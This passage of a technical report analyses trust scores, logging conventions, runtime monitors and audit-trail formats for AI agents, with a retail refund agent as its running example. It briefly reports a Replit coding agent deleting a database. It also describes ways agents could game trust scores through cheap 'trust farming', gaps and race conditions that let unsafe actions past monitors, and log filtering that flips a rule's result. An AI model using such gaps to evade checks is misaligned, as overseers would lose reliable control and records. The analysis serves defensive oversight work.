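Nomotic, which sells software for governing agents and employs Hood, describes its rule in *Dynamic Trust*. Its agents start at 0.5, and an agent left idle over a long weekend falls back to that score. If the rule also raises low scores, a badly behaved agent at 0.3 can get back to 0.5 by doing nothing for 20 hours. The Progressive Trust draft has the same weakness, but its scores decay much more slowly.

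Microsoft's guide defines "daily decay" as twice the number of idle days beyond seven, but this must be the running total of points lost. If the software subtracted that amount every day, an agent would lose 552 points in 30 idle days, while the accompanying text gives a maximum of 46.

It isn't clear that an idle agent should lose any points. If neither the refund agent nor its work has changed over a weekend, the weekend is no reason to trust it less. The retailer can already lower the score whenever it logs a change of model. Time is a proxy for changes the retailer can't see, such as a provider's unannounced update, but those don't happen at a steady rate, as a loss of two points an hour implies.

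Schachter's rule has the advantage of lowering confidence without changing the estimate. But he says it caught a decline in one agent's emails after a model update, which is hard to reconcile with his description, in which the rule applies only to categories that have been idle for a week. An agent with 1,000 successes that keeps working would keep the full weight of all 1,000. To catch a decline in such an agent, the rule would also have to reduce the weight of old evidence while the agent is active.

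### Gaming the score

The calibration guide has five safeguards against the trick that Hu and colleagues describe, of earning a rating on trivial jobs and exploiting it on a large one, and against similar tricks:

- A score can rise by at most 50 points a day.
- An agent must wait seven days before it moves up a tier.
- Violations lower the score at once.
- The software logs every change with a reason.
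- Agents can't edit their own scores.

A new agent with a verified sponsor starts at 600, so it needs at least a week to reach the top tier. This stops someone who wants to build a reputation in an afternoon, but it does little against someone patient, because a €5 refund counts as much as a €200 one and a week of €5 refunds costs little.

Nomotic relies on asymmetry instead. A success adds 0.01 to an agent's score and a violation takes off 0.05, which the company says prevents trust farming. The arithmetic is less reassuring. If an agent violates policy in a share *v* of its actions, its average change per action is

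0.01 × (1 − *v*) − 0.05 × *v*

This is positive whenever *v* is below one in six. An agent that breaks the rules in 10% of its actions gains 0.004 per action on average, and climbs from 0.5 to the maximum in about 125 actions. An agent that breaks them in 1% of its actions also reaches the maximum, only sooner, so the score hardly separates the two. An agent with no violations gets there in 50 actions.

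Nomotic justifies the five-to-one ratio by saying that one serious violation can do more harm than fifty successes prevent. That reasoning would support a ratio of fifty to one, at least for serious violations. However, most of the violations Nomotic counts are actions that its software refused, so they did no harm. The company also considers whether a score is rising or falling. An agent at 0.6 that has been declining for 50 actions gets more scrutiny than a stable one at 0.55.

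Microsoft's formula also gives operators a reason to switch anomaly detectors off. The behaviour component is 1000 when nobody has detected an anomaly, so an operator without an anomaly detector gets the full 250 points.

An outsider could also attack a score. In the *Identity and Trust* specification, when an agent misbehaves, the agents that have dealt with it also lose points. In the tutorial's example, the agent that commits a violation loses 50 points and an agent that has dealt with it loses 7.5. Spreading the penalty can be useful if several agents share a weakness. But a rival could have its own agent do a lot of harmless business with the retailer's agent, then misbehave on purpose to lower the retailer's score.

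### Showing how thin the evidence is

In Microsoft's specification, an agent with a score of 500 may have a long, mediocre record or may have just registered. The software also returns 500 by default when it fails to look up a score, and 500 is enough for the Standard tier. This default conflicts with the specification's own requirement that identity and trust operations "fail closed", meaning that a failed check should lead to a refusal. A handshake that requires 700 would still reject the agent, however.

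Hood's draft handles missing data better. It recommends a score between 0.40 and 0.60 for new agents, but it also lets the issuer publish the components, and a component with too little data is `null` instead of a mid-range number. If an operator had no anomaly detector, the anomaly component would be `null`, whereas Microsoft's formula gives it a perfect score.

The draft also requires a time stamp on each score and suggests a maximum age of 24 hours for a simple query and 30 seconds for a purchase. The 30-second limit conflicts with another recommendation, which lets issuers refresh purchasing agents' scores every five minutes. Scores refreshed on that schedule would be recent enough for a purchase for only 30 seconds of every five minutes. The time stamp also shows when the score was calculated, not how recent the evidence is, so an agent that last worked in March can have a score computed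 ten seconds ago.

Statisticians have a standard way to keep track of how much evidence there is, and Schachter uses it. A Beta distribution shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record so far. It has two parameters, α and β. A new agent starts at Beta(1,1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Each success then adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. (Schachter adds 2 for a rejection, because he wants mistakes to count more.) The mean and standard deviation are

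mean = α / (α + β)

standard deviation = √(αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1)))

Here are two agents with the same mean:

| | Beta(9,1) | Beta(90,10) |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 8 successes, no failures | 89 successes, 9 failures |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Chance that the true success rate is below 80% | 13% | 0.3% |

If the retailer shows only the mean, the agents look equally good. If it wants to be 95% sure that an agent gets at least 80% of refunds right, the agent with 98 cases qualifies easily, but the one with eight doesn't qualify yet. That agent hasn't done anything wrong, so it needs more supervised cases rather than a penalty.

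The calculation assumes that the cases are similar and that the agent doesn't change. If all 98 cases involved a single broken chair, the small standard deviation applies only to cases of that kind.

To decide whether an agent must ask before acting, Schachter multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

stakes × (1 − trust) × uncertainty

Schachter's uncertainty figure is 2 / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of observations, so it is 0.20 for the first agent and 0.02 for the second. With the highest possible stakes, the second agent gets 1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, far below the 0.050 at which one of his own agents had to submit a draft. But the second agent is wrong about 10% of the time, and more evidence makes that rate more certain without reducing the cost of the next mistake. When the refunds are very large, a well-documented error rate that high is a good reason to check them. The previous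 section's comparison of error costs and review costs handles this case correctly. Schachter's formula is more useful for deciding where a little more supervision would teach him the most.

### What an agent could do and what it has tried

In Microsoft's guide, an agent with a verified sponsor starts with a score of 600, whether it can only read a calendar or can pay refunds. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), an open-source trust system whose name stands for "Know Your Agents", separates what an agent can do from how it behaves. Its scores measure risk, so a high score is bad.

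KYA's static score covers what an agent could do. It adds up points for the agent's design: 4 for each tool that can change something, for example, and 30 if no human oversees the agent. The software then multiplies the sum when certain features occur together:

static score = min(100, sum of points × min(2, product of multipliers))

In one of Quadri's test cases, an agent under human oversight has 63 points, which puts it in the "high" band. The agent can run code and accepts input from users. This combination has a multiplier of 1.5, because a user's text might be run as a command. The multiplier raises the score to 94, in the "critical" band. The result lists the combination, so a reviewer can see why the score rose. Across six test cases, the multipliers moved two agents into a higher band.

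A second score covers what the agent has tried to do, usually over the last 24 hours. With *c* as the number of bad events of one kind and *w* as their weight,

conduct score = min(50, sum of *w* × log₂(1 + *c*))

The logarithm keeps one repeated event from dominating the score. One forbidden tool call counts as 1 × *w*, and a thousand count as about 10 × *w*. Quadri wants an agent with one forbidden call and one data leak to look worse than an agent with ten forbidden calls. The formula does this only if a leak weighs at least 2.5 times as much as a forbidden call, since ten forbidden calls count as log₂(11) × *w*, or about 3.5 × *w*.

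KYA's dashboard adds the two scores and caps the total at 100. An agent with a static score of 100 therefore has a total of 100 however badly it behaves, so it is better to read the two scores separately.

When one agent delegates work to another, KYA counts the helper's misconduct against the delegating agent, so an agent can't escape penalties by giving risky steps to disposable helpers. The delegating agent has a separate score that starts at 50 and drops 3 points for each forbidden tool call by a helper. In Quadri's simulated attack, the delegating agent fell into the "risky" band at the fourth such call and was blocked at the twelfth.

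KYA also avoids a feedback loop that Nomotic's design can create. In Nomotic, the trust score influences whether the software allows a borderline action, and every refusal lowers the score. An agent with a low score will be refused more often, which lowers its score further, even if it acts exactly like a better-rated agent. In KYA, refusals feed into the conduct score, but the gates that refuse actions don't use that score.

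Hood describes a related problem, which is that a score that mainly measures whether an agent obeyed its issuer's policies reflects whether the issuer trusts the agent, and an outsider may want to know something else. Compliance has the largest weight in Microsoft's guide, and Nomotic's score consists largely of its own software's verdicts. A payment service would learn little from either score about wrong refunds.

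### Does a high score mean fewer incidents?

All these weights are somebody's judgement. To test whether a score predicts harm, an operator could record every agent's score on the first of the month, count incidents over the following month, and compare the incident rates of high and low scorers. The people who identify incidents shouldn't see the scores. The incidents also need to be real harms, such as wrong payments and exposed data, because a score built from policy violations will predict more policy violations.

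The comparison has to account for how operators use the scores. If agents above 700 may pay refunds and agents below 700 may only read, nearly all wrong refunds will come from the high scorers, and higher scores will seem to predict more incidents. The operator could avoid this by computing scores for a while without acting on them, so that all agents have the same permissions and similar work. The toolkit's "shadow mode" can't replace this trial, because it simulates actions without carrying them out, so mistakes cause no real losses.

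Such a study needs a lot of agents. If 2% of high scorers and 4% of low scorers have an incident in a month, the operator needs about 1,100 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large platform could run a study of that size, but a retailer with a single refund agent couldn't. The score should also predict incidents better than a simple measure, such as last month's number of incidents, because otherwise its weights add nothing.

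None of the schemes in this section reports a study of this kind. Microsoft's guide explains how to set thresholds but gives no incident data to support them, and Nomotic gives none for its rewards and penalties. Hood leaves the formula to whoever issues the score. Schachter reports that his scores began to match the quality of his agents' work once he counted edits, but he gives no figures.

Quadri is the most open about this, writing that KYA's weights come from expert judgement, published guidance and attack tests, and that nobody has calibrated them against incidents. KYA blocked or flagged 89% of 1,200 attack prompts, but that result measures its detectors and doesn't show that agents with high risk scores later cause more harm.

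Quadri tested the static score on one real incident. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database, and Quadri reconstructed the agent's design from the public account. The agent scored 91, which is critical, and KYA's default rules would have sent the deletion to a human first. Quadri calls this "one data point, not a calibration study". He also picked an agent he already knew had caused a disaster. An agent with no human oversight and the power to change live data gets a high score whether or not it ever deletes anything, and the replay can't show how many agents with a score of 91 have worked for years without an incident.

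## One vocabulary for many frameworks: OpenTelemetry

A trust score also depends on what the logging software counts as one event. Suppose the retailer builds its refund agent in one framework and a delivery agent in another. If the first framework logs a refused request as an error and the second logs it as an ordinary reply, the agents will get different scores for the same behaviour.

OpenTelemetry tries to prevent this. The project defines a common format for traces, logs and measurements, and "semantic conventions", which are agreed names for what software records. The names for generative AI begin with `gen_ai`. If every framework used them the same way, the retailer could compare its agents directly and change monitoring vendors without rewriting its rules.

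### What the conventions cover

Four kinds of span matter most for agents:

- `create_agent`: the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service.
- `invoke_agent`: one run of an agent, either on a remote service or inside the program that calls it.
- `invoke_workflow`: a process that coordinates several agents.
- `execute_tool`: one tool call, such as a refund.

In the refund case, one `invoke_agent` span would contain seven `execute_tool` spans, with spans for the model calls in between.

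For a remote agent, OpenTelemetry always requires only two fields, the operation name and the model provider. Libraries add the agent's name, identifier and version when they have them. The provider field is a best guess, because several companies offer models through OpenAI's API. It may list OpenAI when another company's model made the refund decision.

An earlier version of these OpenTelemetry rules gave an agent's span one field for the model the program requested, such as `gpt-4`, and another for the model that answered, such as `gpt-4-0613`. The second field is useful evidence when a provider changes models without notice. The later version lists only the requested model, for both remote agents and agents inside the caller's own program, so the retailer would have to find out elsewhere which model answered.

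Version 1.38 added an event for evaluations, according to a list of changes compiled by the database company Greptime (2026). Operators can use it to log a judgement about the agent's output separately from the output, so it is a derived event.

Recording prompts, replies and tool definitions is opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. Without this content, the log of step 9 shows that the email tool ran but not whose address was in the email. Recording it puts another copy of the exposed address in the log, where more people can read it. The retailer could instead log only whether the address matches the one on the customer's file, but then nobody could later check whether the comparison was right.

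### Still in development

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists the conventions as in "Development". Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that version 1.42 of the general conventions moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. The project's old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now only directs readers to the new repository. Wang (2026) found in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that this repository still had no official release on 21 August.

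Names have already changed in ways that would break monitoring rules. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a rule that searches for the old name finds nothing in new data. Version 1.41 requires each tool span's name to include the tool's name, which the May 2026 issue of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* lists as a breaking change. A rule that looks for spans called exactly `execute_tool` would miss one called `execute_tool refund`.

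These rules fail without warning. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Datadog engineer Groves (2026) warns that mismatched names put zeros on a dashboard without producing an error message. Someone will probably notice that zero token use is wrong, but zero policy violations looks like perfect behaviour.

To protect existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry tells established libraries to keep sending the old format until the operator sets a switch. Two agents built with the same library can therefore produce different fields if the switch is set differently. The official documentation is inconsistent about the default format, which is version 1.36 or earlier in the overview but 1.34 or earlier in the rules for agent spans. Groves reports that OpenTelemetry's own Python libraries still send a format based on 1.28 by default.

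A trust record may cover several years, so each event should include the version of the conventions it follows. The retailer should also keep the original event when it converts old data to new names, in case the conversion is wrong.

### Which events have a standard name?

The conventions for agents predefine nine operations, but none for approvals, refusals, privilege requests, escalations, prompt injections or exposures of personal data. Greptime's list of additions in versions 1.37 to 1.41 doesn't include any of these either. An operator can log an injection alert as an evaluation or a custom event, but another operator may give the same alert a different name.

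The Agent Observability Standard from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, covers more of these events. (It shares the initials AOS with the Agent Operating System but is a separate proposal.) Joch's *Events (Trace)* documents how one product for running agents implements the standard. The standard combines hooks, events and an inventory of each agent's components. At a hook, a program called a Guardian Agent can inspect an action and allow, deny or modify it.

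| Event | Family | OpenTelemetry | Joch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of model or provider | Identity | No event, though fields on successive spans may differ | `ProviderSwitched`, `AgBOMUpdated` |
| Prompt injection detected | Risk | None | None |
| Exposure of personal data | Risk | None | None |
| Action refused by a rule | Risk | At best, an error on a span | `PolicyDenied` |
| Task succeeded or failed | Reliability | Status of the span, with an error code | `ExecutionSucceeded`, `ExecutionFailed` |
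| Privilege request | Autonomy | None | `ApprovalRequested` is the closest |
| Escalation | Autonomy | None | `ApprovalRequested` is the closest |
| Human's decision | Autonomy | None | `ApprovalGranted`, `ApprovalDenied` |
| Stated confidence | Calibration | None | None |

OpenTelemetry covers reliability fairly well and identity in part, which makes sense because engineers started it to find out why software is slow or broken. Joch adds most of what the retailer needs for autonomy. Its `BudgetExceeded` event would also be useful for monitoring the looping agents in *Agents of Chaos*.

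Joch's list also has gaps. Steps 5 and 6 of the refund case might both appear as `ApprovalRequested`, although the agent asks for more authority in step 5 and hands the decision to a human in step 6. Joch describes both `ToolCallApproved` and `ApprovalGranted` as the granting of an approval, so a program that counts both may count some approvals twice. Neither list has a standard way to record that the agent was 90% sure.

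It is also unclear how much of this other products would share. Joch matches only 5 of its 26 event types to a named hook in OWASP's standard, and none of those 5 covers approvals or refusals. Another product could implement the same hooks and record refusals under a different name.

Joch exports ordinary monitoring data under OpenTelemetry's names and adds its own fields, which begin with `joch`. It sends security events in OCSF, a format that security teams use to combine alerts from many products. A refused refund could therefore appear on both the engineers' dashboard and the security team's. Anyone who merges the two sets of records needs to match entries by trace identifier to avoid counting the same refusal twice.

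OpenTelemetry has accepted a proposal that might help fill the gaps. According to Datadog, it lets outside organisations publish their own conventions, building on the central ones, at an address that software can query. A group of payment companies could use this to define a refusal event with agreed reasons, without waiting for OpenTelemetry to add one. The definitions could also mark fields as sensitive, so that software can remove them before storing the data.

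### How a refused refund looks in different logs

In step 4, the agent requests €480 and the payment service refuses. The retailer's own software could instead have blocked the request before it reached the service. The table shows what record each refusal would probably leave, judging by the documentation. LangGraph is a framework that runs an agent as a graph of connected steps, and OpenLIT is a logging library.

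| Recording method | The payment service refuses | The retailer's software blocks the request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry, with a span for each tool call | A tool span, with an error code if the service returned an error | Possibly nothing, because no tool ran |
| OpenLIT | A detail on the parent span | Possibly nothing |
| LangGraph with Ferrando's adapter | A request, then an error | A request and a block, but no completion |
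| Joch | `ToolCallRequested`, then `ToolCallCompleted` | `ToolCallRequested`, then `PolicyDenied` |

The biggest loss is the record of the attempt. OpenTelemetry defines `execute_tool` as the execution of a tool, so a library could reasonably create no span for a call that the retailer's software stopped. The only evidence that the agent tried to pay €480 might then be a rejection message in the chat history, which is opt-in. The amount may also be missing, because it is part of the tool call's arguments, which are opt-in too.

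The reason for the refusal is often lost too. OpenTelemetry predefines a single error type, `_OTHER`, and lets libraries choose the rest from a small set of codes, such as `timeout` or `500`. A request for more than twice the agent's limit is much stronger evidence about its judgement than a timeout is. The retailer should pick one code for this refusal, such as `refund_limit_exceeded`, and use it in every framework. The code still won't help if the payment service sends a normal response containing the word "declined", because without a technical error the tool call counts as a success.

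An error code also doesn't show whether a human made the decision. If the log records only "denied", the refusal could have come from a fixed rule, the payment service or an employee who read the complaint. Joch keeps `PolicyDenied` separate from `ApprovalDenied`. A refusal by an outside company fits neither event and would appear only in the content of `ToolCallCompleted`.

Frameworks also divide the work differently. CrewAI groups agents into "crews", and under OpenTelemetry's conventions it should report a crew as `invoke_workflow`. Google's ADK uses an extra agent to coordinate the others, and reports it as `invoke_agent` too. A job with three worker agents therefore has three agent runs in CrewAI and four in ADK. If one worker fails, the failure rate per run is 33% in CrewAI and 25% in ADK.

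Tool calls have a similar problem. Groves found that OpenLIT attaches them to the parent span instead of giving each its own span. He also warns that if a framework already sends OpenTelemetry data, adding a wrapper library may record everything twice. The refund agent's seven tool calls, including the refused one, could look like this.

| What the software does | Tool spans | Errors | Apparent error rate |
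|---|---|---|---|
| Creates one span per call | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Attaches the calls to the parent span | 0 | 0 | No data, or 0% on a careless dashboard |
| Records each call twice | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Treats "declined" as a normal result | 7 | 0 | 0% |

Recording everything twice doesn't change the rate, but it changes some scores. A scheme with a fixed penalty per error would deduct twice as many points. AWS's score, which uses the last 50 actions, would cover between three and four refund cases instead of about seven.

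### Can software translate between them?

Several projects invented their own naming conventions before the official ones were usable. An abstract in the programme of Open Source Summit Europe (2026) describes these as incompatible names for the same problems. OpenTelemetry's Collector, a program that receives monitoring data and passes it on, now has a component that converts names from two of these projects, OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, to the official ones. This lets operators use the official names without changing their agents.

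Groves also reports that OpenInference's adapters rename correct `gen_ai` fields to `llm` fields, so a retailer with a compliant framework could still receive non-standard data. Spring AI uses the right names but sends every value as text, so a token count arrives as "42" in quotation marks. Groves describes his ranking of the libraries as personal. He gave the talk in May, so some of these faults may have been fixed since.

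A converter can rename fields, but it can't add a refused attempt or an approver's name that the library never recorded. Before comparing two agents, the retailer could run the same test case through both frameworks, with a dummy payment service that refuses a €480 request, and look at what each framework stores. OpenTelemetry's tool Weaver can check the field names, but a person still has to check that the refusal was recorded.

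### Watching an action or holding it

Ferrando's remedy is to standardise only the envelope of each event, not the payload. His software, AgenticRV, works in four steps:

1. An adapter for each framework turns activity into events with the same envelope.
2. Each monitor receives its own view of an event, without the fields it doesn't need or shouldn't see.
3. The software translates each monitor's answer into a common form: permit, reject, inconclusive or error.
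4. A policy combines the answers and chooses a reaction that the adapter can carry out.

A monitor can therefore ignore data it doesn't need, such as customers' emails for a payment-limit monitor or amounts for an email monitor. The retailer can also replace a monitor without changing the framework. The policy will make the same decisions as long as the new monitor gives the same answers in the common form, with the same priority and within the same deadlines.

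The adapters cover LangGraph, the MCP protocol for connecting agents to tools, and the A2A protocol for sending work between agents. They can control only some of what they observe. In LangGraph, the adapter can hold a tool call if the developer has wrapped the tool in a guard, but it can only observe model output, graph steps and interruptions. With A2A, the adapter can hold an outgoing request to another company's agent but can't control what that agent does next.

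The time of an event doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped the action. An MCP adapter may log a request before the tool runs even when it is set only to observe. If the retailer's log has an entry from just before a wrong payment, an investigator might conclude that the monitor could have blocked the payment when it was only observing. So each entry should record whether the software was holding the action at that moment.

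When the software does hold an action, it can allow, log, block or replace it. Ferrando's design also includes asking a human, but his adapters don't support that at these points.

He proves that blocking prevents every unsafe effect if four conditions hold. For refunds, they would be:

- Every refund passes through the gate.
- The gate checks refunds one at a time, against the refunds that really went out.
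- The gate rejects every refund that would break the rule, and its answer is binding.
- If the gate rejects a refund or stops working, the money stays where it is.

The second condition is easy to break. Suppose the limit is €200 per case and the agent sends two requests for €150 at the same moment. If the gate checks both before either payment completes, the total paid is still €0 at each check, so the gate approves both and €300 goes out. The log may still look orderly. To prevent this, the retailer needs software that locks the case until the first payment has finished.

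Standardising only the envelope leaves a lot of work to the operator. In Ferrando's main example, a 57-line function converts events into the form one monitor needs, a 15-line helper classifies content, and another 76 lines connect the monitor. Someone also has to decide what counts as approval. Two retailers would probably write this code differently, so "refused" could again mean two things.

That is acceptable if the retailer only monitors its own agents. If a payment service or an insurer will also read the record, a few payload fields need common names. For refusals, the most useful fields to standardize would be who refused, why, and whether anyone asked a human.

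### Ferrando's tests

The main test used an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent was allowed to run a risky repair only if someone had approved the repair within the last six steps and the agent had saved a backup within the last three. It also had to keep secrets out of its reports and send the reports only to approved addresses. One monitor checked the timing and relied on a yes-or-no label for secrets. Another checked the report's text and destination but had no information about approvals.

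Ferrando ran seven sequences of actions containing 34 tool requests, of which six were unsafe.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Timing only | 2 | 0 |
| Reports only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The timing monitor missed a report to an unapproved address and another wrongly labeled as free of secrets. The retailer would run the same risk if it logged only whether the addresses in the step 9 email matched. The report monitor missed one repair with no approval and one whose approval was too old.

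A script chose the actions in this test, and Ferrando built the sequences around the rules that his monitors check. The test shows that two very different monitors can control the same agent, and each caught something the other missed. It can't show how many unsafe requests they would stop in a real company. Ferrando also ran the timing monitor with a small language model choosing the actions, but only once for each of four scenarios.

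He checked the timing monitor more thoroughly. A separate program calculated the correct answer for every possible sequence of up to four events, drawn from six kinds of event, and the monitor's answer matched in all 5,910 comparisons.

Filtering can also change a rule's result. The timing monitor counts steps, and a completed tool call takes two, one for the request and one for the result. An approval that is seven steps old should fail the six-step rule. If an engineer filters out one harmless tool call to save space, the same approval looks five steps old and passes. A rule based on clock time would not have this problem.

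### What logging costs

In Ferrando's measurements, sending an event through the software and a first monitor took about a millisecond. A guarded tool took 1.2 milliseconds per call with eight monitors and 0.3 with none. At 1.2 milliseconds each, 100,000 tool calls a day would take about two minutes of computing. Writing each record to a file added less than a tenth of a millisecond.

These monitors did no real work and ran on the same computer, so the figures are a minimum. A monitor that uses a language model to read every email might take seconds. The percentages, however, make the overhead look larger than it would be in practice. Instrumenting a trivial LangGraph program made it about four times slower, but the program took only 0.2 milliseconds to begin with. The added delay would be negligible for an agent that waits two seconds for its model.

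Storage is a bigger problem, because an agent's program sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds the chat history that the model received. If every model call logs it in full, and each step adds *m* kilobytes, a session with *n* model calls stores

*m* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

The refund case, with eight model calls and 2 kilobytes per step, takes 72 kilobytes, while storing each message once would take 16. A coding session with 300 calls takes about 90 megabytes instead of 0.6. The spans for agents and workflows can hold additional copies of the same messages.

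An earlier version of the conventions used a separate event for each message. Greptime reports that long conversations produced so many events that people struggled to search and connect them. Storing each message once and referring to it from the spans would solve the storage problem, but the retailer would have to build that or find a product that does it. OpenTelemetry lets libraries shorten messages, but shortening them could remove the hidden instruction from step 3.

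The other way to save money is to keep only some traces. Joch can keep everything, keep a random share, or record everything and then keep only the "interesting" traces. If ten cases in one day expose personal data and the retailer keeps a random 10% of its traces, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it keeps none of the ten.

Selecting the interesting traces avoids this but distorts the failure rate. Suppose customers reopen 24 of 400 refunds, a true failure rate of 6%. The retailer waits a month, then keeps all 24 of those traces and a random tenth of the other 376, or about 38. Now 24 of the 62 stored traces are failures, or 39%. To recover the true rate, the retailer has to count each of the 38 ten times, so it must record with each trace the probability that it would be kept.

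OpenTelemetry recommends that libraries provide the operation, the provider and the requested model when a span begins, because they help in deciding what to keep. But they can't be used to predict that the payment service is about to refuse. The retailer could sensibly keep a short record of every payment, refusal and approval, and only a sample of the long conversations around them.

### When several companies hold the log

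Even a retailer that stores everything has only part of the story. In the refund case, the information is spread out like this:

| Company | What it knows |
|---|---|
| Retailer | The complaint, the tool calls and the employee's decision |
| Model provider | The prompts it received and the exact model that answered |
| Payment service | Why it refused €480, and whether the €80 arrived |
| Email provider | Whether the message with the wrong address reached anyone |

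A shared trace identifier helps connect these records. If the retailer sends its identifier with each payment request and the payment service stores it, the two can later match their records. Groves warns that a single layer that doesn't follow the conventions breaks the chain. Ferrando points out that matching identifiers doesn't establish the order of events across companies or show what happened inside another company's agent.

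Splitting the data also affects what each company can safely allow. In the test where Ferrando's monitors blocked both legitimate reports, the approvals happened in LangGraph, but the reports went out through MCP, and the monitors had access only to MCP. Similarly, a payment service receives a request for €80 but has no view of the employee who approved it. Ferrando's monitors ignored an agent's own claim of approval, and the payment service should too.

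The retailer could fix this without sharing its whole log. Its approval system could use a key unavailable to the agent to sign a short statement containing the case number, the amount and the time of the decision. The payment service could then check the signature before paying, without seeing the complaint, the customer's address or anything else in the conversation.

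## Logs as evidence: the Agent Audit Trail draft and EU law

The payment service needs the retailer's signed approval only until it pays. A regulator or court may need the log a year later, after the retailer has had time, and perhaps a reason, to edit it. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs but doesn't specify how to prove that a log is complete and unaltered. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft proposes a way to prove this.

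### What the AI Act requires

The logging duties cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be. The duties fall on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it. A retailer that builds and uses its own hiring agent could be both.

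According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to:

- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- monitor the system after its release
- monitor its operation in use.

Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For a hiring agent, the company has to decide which events are relevant. Article 12 doesn't mention hashes or signatures, and it doesn't specify whether the system should write a record before or after the action.

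Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* has the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so an employer that rents a hiring agent may have very little to keep. Six months may also be too short, because the log may be gone if a rejected applicant complains in the eighth month.

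Providers must also report serious incidents, within the time limits in the European Commission's *Article 73*.

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The reporting periods start when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. They are maximums, and a provider that has established a likely link between the incident and its system must report at once, even if the report is incomplete. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that serious incidents also include serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

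Article 73 doesn't settle whether a company is "aware" of an incident when a detector raises an alarm or when a person reads it. If a hiring agent's detector flags a problem on 1 March and an employee confirms it on 12 March, the 15-day reporting deadline could fall on 16 or 27 March. The log should therefore contain the times of both the flag and the confirmation.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Complying is difficult when the agent writes to its memory after every case, so the provider should save a copy of the agent before it handles another one.

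### When the rules apply

Sharif's draft, dated 19 August 2026, says the Act applies in full from 2 August 2026. This was already out of date, because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, had entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now says the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I.

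The start date for incident reporting is less clear. The copy of *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission's list of the rules it began enforcing on that date doesn't include the rules for those systems. The duty therefore probably applies to few systems before December 2027.

Sharif also misplaces several of the Act's requirements:

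- The draft treats the list for biometric systems as if it applied to every high-risk system.
- It attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26.
- It claims that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards, which the article does not.
- It matches the "reference database" to the agent's name, version and model, although the Act means the database that a biometric system searches.

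A company could therefore fill in every field of the format and still not comply.

The Agent Audit Trail draft also claims to support two technical standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging and was still a draft in 2025, but the Agent Audit Trail draft describes it as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 5338. prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard, as the "pr" indicates, and covers logging, human oversight and transparency. Following a draft standard doesn't give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

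### The format

The Agent Audit Trail is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 19 February 2027. Its author, Sharif, labels it "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for the March version lists no intended status.

Each record is a small JSON file with 12 mandatory fields. Four concern the record's place in the log: its identifier, its time, and the previous record's identifier and hash. Another four cover the agent's name, software version, session and identity level. The last four are the type of action, its details, its outcome and the phase, meaning whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action.

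There are seven action types.

| Action type | Use | Refund case |
|---|---|---|
| `lifecycle` | A session starts or ends, or a key or setting changes | Step 1 |
| `tool_call` | The agent calls a tool | Steps 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9 |
| `tool_response` | The tool replies | The replies to those calls |
| `decision` | The agent makes a decision | Its conclusion that €480 is due |
| `escalation` | The agent refers something to a human or a higher authority | Step 6, and step 5 at a stretch |
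| `delegation` | The agent gives work to another agent | None |
| `error` | Something goes wrong | None |

The five outcomes are `success`, `failure`, `timeout`, `denied` and `escalated`. When the outcome is `denied`, a record can include one of nine refusal codes. They cover an insufficient identity level, a missing permission, a replayed action, a reused one-time number, an old timestamp, a revoked agent, a sanctioned party, a wrong order of steps and an unknown action. There is no code for exceeding a spending limit, but operators can add their own codes.

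Here is step 4, the refused €480 refund, with shortened identifiers and hashes:

```json
{
  "record_id": "7c1e...",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T10:14:03.120Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:shop-refunds.example",
  "agent_version": "2.1.0",
  "session_id": "b52f...",
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "refund",
    "parameters_hash": "5d41..."
  },
  "outcome": "denied",
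  "trust_level": "L2",
  "record_phase": "post_execution",
  "parent_record_id": "e09a...",
  "prev_hash": "9c1b...",
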